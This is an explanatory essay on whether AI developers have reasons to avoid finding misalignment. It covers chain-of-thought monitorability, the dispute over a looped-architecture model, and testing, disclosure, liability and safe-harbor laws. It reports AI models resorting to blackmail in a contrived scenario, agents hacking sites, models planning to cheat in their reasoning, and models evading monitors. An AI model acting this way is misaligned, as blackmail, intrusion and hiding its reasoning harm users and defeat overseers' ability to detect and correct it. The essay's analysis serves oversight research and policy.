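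Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described the second behavior in a post on X and deleted it after people quoted it as though it were a product feature. Emad Mostaque, the former head of the AI company Stability AI, urged people to stop using Claude until Anthropic turned the behavior off. Headlines presented blackmail as peculiar to Claude.

It was not. The next month Anthropic put 16 models from several developers through the scenario with the executive's emails. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The developers had been selling models with much the same tendency, and the public connected it with Anthropic because Anthropic had gone looking and written down what it found. (The scenario was highly contrived, so none of these rates says much about ordinary use.)

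Customers do not seem to have minded for long. Reuters put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $3 billion at the end of May 2025, and Anthropic reported more than $5 billion that August. Sales might have grown faster without the headlines, and the demand came largely from programmers, who had little reason to care about a fictional affair. But a loss large enough to scare a company out of testing would probably have been visible, and Anthropic kept publishing such results. The harm to Bowman was more obvious, and a researcher who has been through that may describe the next finding more blandly.

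People forgive a behavior in a simulation much more easily than a break-in at a government website, so this episode is a poor guide to what happened in 2026. When OpenAI confirmed that its agents had meddled with American government sites, Albanese cited the confirmation as evidence that there were "dozens" of such cases. The harm to OpenAI there came at least partly from its candor. Its silence about the wiki also hurt it, because that added a story about what its leaders had hidden to the story about the agents. Silence does a company more harm than candor only if someone finds out, and anyone could have found the wiki posts because they were on a public site.

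### Developers that publish little

Other developers have published much less for the public to criticize. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without one and added it the following month. In the LessWrong discussion of *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, one commenter, drawing on Mowshowitz's reviews of several releases, complained that Google DeepMind still had not improved its alignment reporting by the time of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

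Google's thin reports could mean that it searches little, that it searches hard but doesn't publish the results, or that its models misbehave less. The 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash makes the third doubtful as a general explanation, at least for 2025. Outsiders can't use that figure, or anything else they can measure from a finished product, to tell which of the other two is right.

Outsiders can close part of the gap by testing released models, as Anthropic did. They are much less likely to find what happens during training or inside a developer's own network, where most of the incidents in the table began. The Nightingale Collective could reconstruct the wiki posts because the agents had written them on a website with a public edit history, but no outsider could have read the notes in Artifactory.

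## Model designs that make reasoning harder to read

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said the reasoning that OpenAI's agents had written down was one of the only ways to piece together what happened in the Hugging Face attack (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). A model that wrote down less of its reasoning would leave a poorer record of an attack. A developer can therefore miss misalignment because of how it builds a model, even if it tests the model thoroughly.

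### Why models write out their reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can't go back to an earlier one. To continue a long calculation, the model has to write an intermediate result into its text, where the early layers can use it when computing the next token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore describe written reasoning as the model's working memory. For example, if a problem takes 200 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model can do 20 in one pass through its layers, it needs ten passes and must write something down after each of the first nine.

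People can usually follow a model's written reasoning because the model learned to write from human text. Models also tend to write out their reasoning on easier problems that they could solve without doing so. This helps monitors, but later models could lose the tendency.

A model's reasoning is useful for finding misalignment because developers can choose to reward only the final result during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards success at tasks. A model then loses no reward for planning to cheat in its chain of thought, even if it would lose reward for admitting the cheating in its answer. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can be "far more effective" than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. Finding no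 misbehavior in the reasoning is weaker evidence than finding some, because if a task is short enough for the model to do without writing, the harmful part of the computation may never appear in the text.

### What weakens the written record

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a reader can follow a model's written reasoning (legibility) and whether that reasoning contains the steps that led to the answer (coverage). Training can reduce either. Models trained only on whether their answers are right may drift away from ordinary English, because nothing rewards them for being understood. If developers also grade the reasoning, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, it may stop reflecting how the model reached its answer.

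OpenAI once accidentally graded its models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and disclosed this after discovering it. Its own investigation concluded that the training was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. OpenAI also let Redwood Research review its evidence. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer wrote that this evidence had removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

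A developer could also have a commercial reason to grade the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues considered asking companies to show users the chain of thought, so that users could report problems, but made no recommendation for or against it. They feared companies would then train the reasoning to "look safe" to avoid legal and reputational trouble. A company that did this would have fewer embarrassing transcripts but know less about its models.

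Korbak and colleagues also warned about changes to the structure of the network. If a model can do many more steps internally before it writes anything, it may not need to put its reasoning into words at all. Some of the loss may also come simply from making models better. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and colleagues, reported on two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without writing its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes there. Models that had learned to predict text better could do more without writing, as could models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The researchers admit that the measures are imperfect, but they concluded that models will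 become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

### What researchers asked of developers

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, had more than 30 authors, including Pachocki and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It recommended that developers build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It suggested that a developer might consider whether to proceed at all with a new architecture if people could not monitor its reasoning, and should document the decision in the system card. It also suggested that the developer might go back to an earlier saved version of a model if monitorability fell during training.

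The paper accepted that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment, and it warned that a firm commitment to preserve written reasoning in its current form could block better safety methods. Two months later, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) took a stronger position. It described the field as "unprepared" for models with opaque reasoning that can tell when they are being tested, and urged developers to preserve transparent reasoning until better methods existed.

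### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a method called *recurrent depth*, or looped Transformers. Such a model runs its computation through some of the same layers several times before it produces a token. If the model in the earlier example ran all its layers four times, it could do 80 steps in a pass and would need to write something down only twice in a 200-step problem. What it wrote might be perfectly legible, but it would cover less of the reasoning. Kahn explains that the method can save substantial computing power, and that many business customers were complaining about the cost of advanced models.

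Pachocki and several colleagues replied that the article had caused undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki wrote on X that OpenAI had worked to preserve monitoring since its first reasoning models. He expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes." He promised more details of Astra's design later.

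When OpenAI released Astra, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's monitorability had decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol and that its chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding that monitorability was significantly lower at most lengths of output. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, largely in tests that instructed it to do so. The company called preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program" and concluded that it also needed ways to audit models without reading their reasoning.

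Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if The Information was right, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. That goes further than the 2025 paper, which asked companies to test, publish and consider. But OpenAI's own appeal that September reads like advice not to build such a model yet. Others worried less about Astra than about the next models, and told Kahn that competitors would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. *Caution*, an opinion piece in Mint, likewise treats unreadable reasoning as a commercial advantage that could start a race.

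The November study partly supports Pachocki. If better text prediction alone lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, some of Astra's loss would have happened with an ordinary architecture. But the study found that architecture matters too. Separating the two effects would require comparing Astra with a version trained the same way without the loops, which only OpenAI could build.

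### Proposals for a common limit

Companies have not yet agreed on a rule about readable reasoning. According to thezvi, efforts toward a shared standard continued inside OpenAI, and when three safety researchers the company had dismissed urged it to preserve monitorability, it told staff that it "strongly agreed."

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI systems better, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He wanted to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) gives the figures that OpenAI disclosed on a logarithmic scale: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics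 appearing below 0.8. Pachocki expected more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, along with further deterioration in the main methods of auditing alignment.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. Infobae found no signed agreement and no public reply from another laboratory. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that it doesn't say who would verify compliance. Companies' scores are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their score per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 120, the one that splits it into 120 tokens scores 1.0 and the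 one that splits it into 160 scores 0.75.

A limit of this kind would still avoid a weakness of Anthropic's old pause promise, which gave the company a reason not to declare a model dangerous. Developers routinely measure perplexity during training, so one that wanted to stay ignorant could hardly avoid knowing the number. But a limit on perplexity alone would not have settled the dispute over Astra, because two models with the same perplexity can differ in how much of their reasoning they write down.

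Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies report their models' *opaque serial depth*, roughly the longest chain of computation a model can perform without putting any of it into readable text. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, and outside experts would verify the figures and run their own experiments. Each company would also publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability. A commenter on *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is researchers' name for unreadable internal reasoning) preferred a promise of transparency to a required score, arguing that companies would try to game a score.

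In September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Altman has connected common limits with the standards the signatories promised to develop. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on December 3 to dates for hiring auditors and for announcing how they would monitor their models' alignment. The White House's list of dates included nothing about keeping reasoning readable.

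### Blindness, recklessness or a trade-off

The earlier calculation shows how a developer could choose a less readable design without any wish to be ignorant. With a test that caught serious misalignment 80% of the time, the developer's expected cost was 21 + 100*s* million dollars, where *s* is its share of the harm. If a less readable design cuts the detection rate to 50%, the expected cost becomes 15 + 250*s* million dollars. A developer that pays for 8% of the harm then expects to pay $35 million instead of $29 million, so it will choose the design if that saves more than $6 million in computing. Counting all the harm, the expected cost rises from $121 million to $265 million.

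A prosecutor arguing that such a design is willful blindness could start from the developer's knowledge that its model sometimes misbehaves, which OpenAI had from its deployment simulation of Astra. A developer that knows this and still removes its best view of the model's intentions goes further than one that cancels a single test, because it will know less about every later incident. The design also resembles the practice at GM, where staff stopped taking notes at safety meetings, because a model that writes less leaves less for a court to read.

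The two-part test in *Global-Tech* is nevertheless hard to satisfy. A developer can know that a model occasionally misbehaves without believing it highly probable that the model sabotages customers' systems. Choosing a cheaper design is also not necessarily an attempt to avoid knowledge. If Janis, the landlord in *Giovanetti*, had switched from a road that passed the gambling house to a faster one that he knew did not, he would just have been getting to work sooner. GM's staff gained nothing from not taking notes except the lack of a record, whereas looping saves money. OpenAI also measured what it had lost and published the result, which a company trying to preserve deniability would be unlikely to do.

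The *Heredia* decision makes this defense less secure, since prosecutors there did not have to prove that the defendant avoided the truth in order to preserve a defense. Prosecutors of a developer would still have to show that the avoidance was deliberate. The better case for willful blindness would probably come later, if the developer came to suspect a specific kind of sabotage, found nothing in the reasoning, and declined to use other tools because it preferred to leave the question open. That refusal would be the avoidance, and the earlier design choice would help explain how it became possible.

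Recklessness fits more easily, because it requires only awareness of a serious and unjustified risk, not a wish to stay ignorant. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about the risk. Its chief scientist had signed the 2025 paper, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., April 2026) called monitorability an important part of the company's safety strategy. Wildeford called the design "potentially reckless." The dispute is over whether the risk was unjustified.

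In OpenAI's favor, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the test of whether a model accepts a reviewer's refusal. Testers can count violations there without reading the model's reasoning, so the loss of monitorability doesn't undermine the result, though a model could still distort it by recognizing the test. OpenAI also added misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power, and says it limited the looping. Engineers routinely make tradeoffs like this, and a model that respects restrictions better may be safer overall even if its reasoning is harder to read.

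However, some of the reassuring evidence depends on the ability that OpenAI gave up. If Astra writes down fewer incriminating thoughts, a monitor that relies on its reasoning will flag it less often, even if it behaves no better. Apollo's figures have the same problem because they count how often Astra *voiced* awareness of a test, and it may have been aware more often. OpenAI had acknowledged in 2025 that its research on hidden misalignment relied on being able to read and trust models' reasoning.

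Internal documents could settle much of this. The most useful would be a prediction about this particular design, written before OpenAI committed to it, because general warnings prove only general awareness. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains that a developer can calculate its measure from the architecture and training plan before training begins. A developer that had the figure and went ahead took a known risk, while one that had the method and refused to calculate the figure would be closer to willful blindness.

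The alternatives that managers rejected would show how much they valued monitorability. If engineers offered a version with fewer loops that cost 2% more to run, and managers refused it without discussing oversight, their choice would look reckless. If the more readable version cost three times as much, or behaved worse in tests, refusing it would look more like an ordinary trade-off. A message recommending the loops because they would produce fewer flagged transcripts would be more serious than a reckless refusal, since it would suggest that the sender wanted to avoid finding misalignment.

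A developer would lose less by giving up some written reasoning if it could already detect misalignment from a model's activations. The critique *Astra is hard to monitor* found no promising backup at OpenAI, which was investing more in other techniques for looking inside its models but was not using them. On the day it released the model, OpenAI said that it needs methods beyond the chain of thought, which also suggests that it had no replacement ready.

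## Laws that require, reward or discourage looking

A government that wants developers to look harder for misalignment can require them to test their models or to disclose what they learn. It can also hold them liable for harm regardless of what they knew, or protect those who test from some of the consequences of a bad result. Governments have tried all of these in other industries, with mixed success. Most AI laws so far combine testing with disclosure, and the question for each is whether a developer that looked less hard would have less to report.

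### Ordering companies to test

In the earlier calculation, a developer that expected to pay for 2% of the harm would lose $10 million on average by releasing its model untested and $23 million by testing it first. If a regulator could see whether the developer had tested, a fine of just over $13 million for not testing would make testing the less expensive choice, because the developer would be certain to pay it. A fine only on untested models that later proved misaligned would have to be ten times as large, since only one model in ten is misaligned.

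But suppose the developer could also run a cursory test that costs $1 million and catches only 10% of misaligned models. The developer's total cost would then average $12 million. To avoid the fine, it would run the cursory test, satisfy the regulator, and release nearly as many misaligned models as before.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to test the software they use to screen job applicants. Employers must hire an independent auditor every year to check the software for race and gender bias, post the report on their websites, and tell applicants about the software. Auditors compare how often the software selects people from each group. If it advances 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6, and American regulators usually look more closely at anything below 0.8.

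For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked at 391 employers as a job seeker would, and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if the software substantially assists a decision, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its software meets this test, and two employers with identical software can reach different answers. A student who found no report could not tell whether the employer used no such software, had decided that the law didn't cover its software, or had run an audit and kept it private.

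The researchers also found a financial reason to avoid auditing. The largest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. No federal body had promised not to use a published audit against the employer. The researchers concluded that employers had a strong incentive toward "deliberate ignorance." Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, as one would expect if employers with worse results kept them private, though vendors may also have designed their software to clear that mark.

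Enforcement did little to change this. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. By early November 2024, Gerchick (2025) could find only 44 audit reports. In December 2025, the State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies (AI Audits USA, *Local Law 144 statistics*).

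Laws on advanced AI mostly don't let companies decide whether they are covered. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. American state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶, as does the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. The bill counts later modifications as well as the original training run, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Developers have to plan their computing before training, so they can hardly avoid learning that such a law applies.

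Article 55 of the AI Act also directly requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial tests. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control. It also lists tendencies to look for, such as seeking power or resisting changes to a model's goals, so it covers alignment evaluations as well as tests of ability.

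The chapter regulates search effort directly, so a weak search is a breach even though it may leave the developer with less misalignment to report. Signatories promise state-of-the-art elicitation, which should reduce both the chance of missing a behavior and the chance that the model deceives its testers. They must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable. A developer that ran 10,000 simulations its model recognized as tests would have trouble showing that it had complied, even if every result was clean.

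How strict the rule is depends on what counts as state of the art. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code requires state-of-the-art risk modeling without defining it, and that experts have not agreed on a definition. Alignment testing has a similar problem, because models often recognize the best available tests as tests. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone would be about $500 million. The Act targets models that developers put on the European market, so it probably constrains a model that is never released much less.

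California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers choose their own tests. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The state can penalize a developer that doesn't follow its framework, but a framework that promised only modest tests would be easy to follow. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A summary with little detail could embarrass the developer but still comply with the law.

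New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 went further and prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that prohibition out of the final law. Illinois has also added a law, SB 315, which Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, groups with California's and New York's as the flagship state laws on AI.

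### Ordering companies to disclose

Disclosure rules can reduce testing, as economic theory suggests. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI developers report the results of their safety evaluations, incidents and near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts. But they warned that a legal duty to disclose test results "may deter some developers from conducting rigorous safety tests in the first place."

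Kolt and his colleagues offer this as a possibility and give no evidence of a developer that was deterred. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which employed two of the others and had an interest in lighter duties. American chemical regulation gives better evidence. Under a 1976 law, a company that obtained information suggesting that a chemical posed a substantial risk had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at once, but the duty did not require it to look for such information. The EPA could order tests only after showing that there was reason to worry, and it usually lacked the data to do so. By 2005 it had required testing of fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews.

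In 1991 the EPA suspected that companies were also withholding results they should have reported, so it offered an amnesty. A company that searched its files and turned over what it found would pay a fixed amount per study, up to $1 million in total. More than 100 companies joined and together handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports.

The amnesty addressed concealment, but it could not help with the many tests that nobody had run. In 1998 the EPA found that, of the roughly 3,000 chemicals companies produced or imported in the largest quantities, 43% had no basic toxicity data in public and only 7% had a full set. The reporting rule was not the only cause, since tests cost money and no customer was demanding them. Still, companies had been under a strict duty to report known dangers for two decades, and ignorance remained widespread. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to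 order tests.

Rules for reporting AI incidents have the same gap, because a developer can report only what it notices. Carefully choosing what starts the reporting deadline can narrow the gap. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes federal rules under which the deadline would start when the developer discovers an incident or learns facts that would lead it to reasonably believe one has occurred. The table compares this with existing rules and with the car safety law that GM broke.

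| Rule | What starts the deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| American car safety law | Deciding that a defect affects safety, or the point at which the company should have decided | 5 working days |
| American consumer product rules | Having information that suggests a serious hazard, including what due care would have revealed | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
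| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Learning of an incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Becoming aware that the developer's model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Anthropic's proposal | Discovering an incident, or facts that would lead to a reasonable belief in one | 15 days |

When Hochul announced the final deal on the RAISE Act, her office said the 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a developer *determines* that an incident has occurred. If courts read the law that way, a developer could postpone the deadline by delaying that determination, as GM did.

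The consumer product rules are the most demanding. The Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by carefully analyzing complaints, engineering studies and other information it already has. Under such a rule, OpenAI's reporting period might have begun soon after July 11, when its agents got into Hugging Face, because OpenAI already held the agents' written reasoning. Under the AI rules in the table, it would probably have begun on July 20, when OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents. Even the consumer rule covers only information a company has, so it would not help when a developer cancelled the run that would have produced the information.

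Most misbehavior also falls outside what American states ask developers to report. SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so invented earnings figures would not qualify.

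SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without that exception, every successful test for deception could create a legal duty to report, and developers would have a reason to run easier tests. The exception is sensible, but its scope is sometimes unclear. The Hugging Face attack came out of an evaluation designed to elicit hacking, and lawyers could disagree about whether that evaluation was also meant to elicit deception.

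An analysis by the California Assembly lists the changes legislators made late in the process that weakened SB 53's reporting rules. Legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm, which excludes near misses. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public reports. Developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

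Keeping findings confidential can encourage testing. In the earlier calculation, a duty to publish findings cost the developer $300 million in lost business, so it would test only if it expected to pay for more than 11.25% of the harm. If it could instead report the same finding to a regulator that kept it secret, and lost no business as a result, the threshold would fall back to 5.25%. Kolt and colleagues recommend a similar scheme, in which governments would receive everything, while competitors and outside experts would receive only safety information, with the developer's name removed if that information was damaging.

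When developers report findings to a regulator in private, customers and researchers learn less, and the regulator may do nothing about bad news. Kolt and colleagues themselves list governments' limited ability to analyze such reports as a problem. Secrecy is easier to justify for individual findings than for the fact that a test took place, how long it lasted and how often the model recognized it as a test. Publishing those details would reveal little about a bad result but a lot about how hard the developer searched.

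### Making companies pay whatever they knew

If a company has to pay for harm regardless of what it knew, it gains nothing in court by staying ignorant. Under the American Superfund law of 1980, for example, the current owner of a polluted site can be liable for cleaning it up, even if somebody else polluted it and the owner did not know about it. In 1986 Congress made an exception for owners who had made all appropriate inquiries before buying and had found nothing.

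Buyers and their banks responded by routinely commissioning environmental assessments when commercial land is sold. A basic assessment involves searching records and visiting the site, but not normally taking soil samples. Buyers often do no more than the exception requires. Liability also discourages some existing owners from looking. They leave land idle if they suspect it is contaminated, because a sale would bring an assessment, which might find something expensive to clean up.

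The closest equivalent for AI is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, so if other developers had published a test that would have exposed the problem, a developer that never ran it would have difficulty using the defense.

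The directive protects individuals, who can claim for injury, damage to their property and lost data. If a model switched off a business's monitoring software, the business would need another legal basis for a claim. In the United States, only the state can sue under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so victims depend on ordinary negligence and product liability law, including the duty to test that the judges recognized in *Borel*.

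Liability also has a limit, because a catastrophe could cost more than a developer and its insurers could pay. For the worst kinds of misalignment, liability therefore reduces the incentive not to look but does not remove it.

### Protecting companies that test

Kolt and colleagues recommend safe harbors modeled on existing environmental and financial rules. These protect a company from some legal consequences if it tests, reports or corrects in good faith. Jackson and colleagues also support safe harbors. Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who asked, among many other things, what protects a developer, evaluator or government body that discloses a danger before anyone has a remedy. Jackson and colleagues argue that without protection, these organizations have strong reasons to suppress the information.

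The EPA's Audit Policy, adopted in 1995, is the best-known environmental safe harbor. A company that finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine. It still has to give up any money it saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm, and it covers only violations found through checks that the law did not already require. A similar condition for AI would exclude problems found through many of the tests that European rules now require.

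Companies have used the policy a great deal, but mostly for minor violations. The economists Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that companies reported with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and the self-reported ones more often concerned paperwork than pollution. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that a facility was more likely to report itself if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against it, and if it received immunity from prosecution. This suggests that a safe harbor works better when companies expect someone else to find the violation. AI developers have less reason to expect this, because few outsiders can see inside their networks.

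A 1996 amendment to American lending law protects the results of some tests that banks run to check themselves for discrimination. For example, a bank may send pairs of testers to its branches, one Black and one white, who pose as borrowers with the same finances. Regulators and people suing the bank generally cannot obtain the results, provided that the bank takes corrective action when the tests show that it probably discriminated. The protection covers only tests that create new information, not analyses of existing loan files. The bank must still disclose that it ran a test, the method it used and the period covered, and it loses the protection if it cites the results in its defense.

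A similar rule for AI could protect the results of a new alignment evaluation while still letting courts obtain logs of real use. It would reward a developer for looking where it otherwise would not have, without hiding evidence of harm that had already happened. It would fit poorly with system cards, though, because a developer that published its results would give up the protection. The lending rule keeps test results out of public view, so it is hard to judge whether it has led banks to test more.

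Aviation offers a different kind of protection, for people who report mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge, but only their own company had learned of it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, lets pilots and others report such mistakes in confidence, and NASA removes the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty from the regulator, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

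The system has collected more than two million reports. Jackson and colleagues' workshop cited it as a model for an independent body that could receive information companies hesitate to give regulators. Such a body would suit an engineer who has noticed something odd in a model's behavior, or a developer that has had a near miss. It would do less to make developers search for misalignment. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude usually finds out, but a developer may never learn that its model is misaligned unless it runs the right test.

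The main objection to safe harbors is that they protect careless companies. Suppose the developer from the earlier calculation expects to pay for 10% of the harm. On average, releasing the model untested costs it $50 million, the token test costs $48 million and the full test costs $31 million, so it runs the full test. Now suppose a law excuses any developer that has tested its model, however superficially, from paying for harm the test missed. The token test then costs the developer $3 million and the full test $21 million, so it switches to the token test. The expected cost to society rises from $121 million to $453 million.

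If the law protected only developers that ran the full test, the developer would keep running it, and the threshold for testing would fall from 5.25% to 4.2%. In this example, a badly designed safe harbor does far more harm than a well-designed one does good. A legislator who doubts that regulators can tell a thorough alignment test from a superficial one should therefore be wary of trading away victims' compensation. Waiving only punitive fines, as the EPA does, is much less risky.

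An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given AI developers a safe harbor. The state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had a defense against lawsuits by people those models injured. Whether this rewarded real searching would have depended on how demanding the certifiers were, and they would have competed for developers' business. By contrast, Anthropic's June framework recommended that complying with federal rules should give a company no immunity, safe harbor or presumption against liability under state law.

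### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours.

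The dispute was mainly about when the government could stop a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the draft bill would allow this only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could act on its own. Wiblin reports that the government would also have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, that the judge would not defer to the department's view, and that an order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

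These conditions favor a developer that looks less hard. To prove an imminent danger, the government would need evidence about the model, and much of that would come from the developer's own tests and the evaluators it paid. The less they found, the weaker the government's case would be. Anthropic's June framework handled this better. It would have let an agency seek fines or a ban on further releases if an evaluation was missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. Inadequate testing of existing models could therefore have been enough on its own to stop a developer from releasing new ones. Under the draft bill, as Business Today describes it, a court could halt a model only after the government had shown the danger itself.

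*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Nathan Calvin at length. Calvin thought the bill would protect people from catastrophe less than existing law does. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was less critical, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. But he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in its emergency powers and in the regulator's power to write rules. He also criticized it for not requiring the government to license evaluators, who would otherwise compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome reviews.

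Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi reproduces and replies to in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft put the June framework into legislative language and was open to improvement. He argued that halting a model is a substantial power, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government can never use that power. He pointed out that the thresholds came from existing California law. He also said the draft went further than earlier proposals, because courts could halt a developer's internal use of a model and developers would have to report a model that escaped containment and got into outside systems.

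Thezvi welcomed the power over internal use but objected that the thresholds were too high, since the Hugging Face attack had caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. Cimino's description suggests that OpenAI would have had to report that attack, but a court could not have stopped the model because of it unless the government persuaded a judge that a far worse attack was imminent. Thezvi wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

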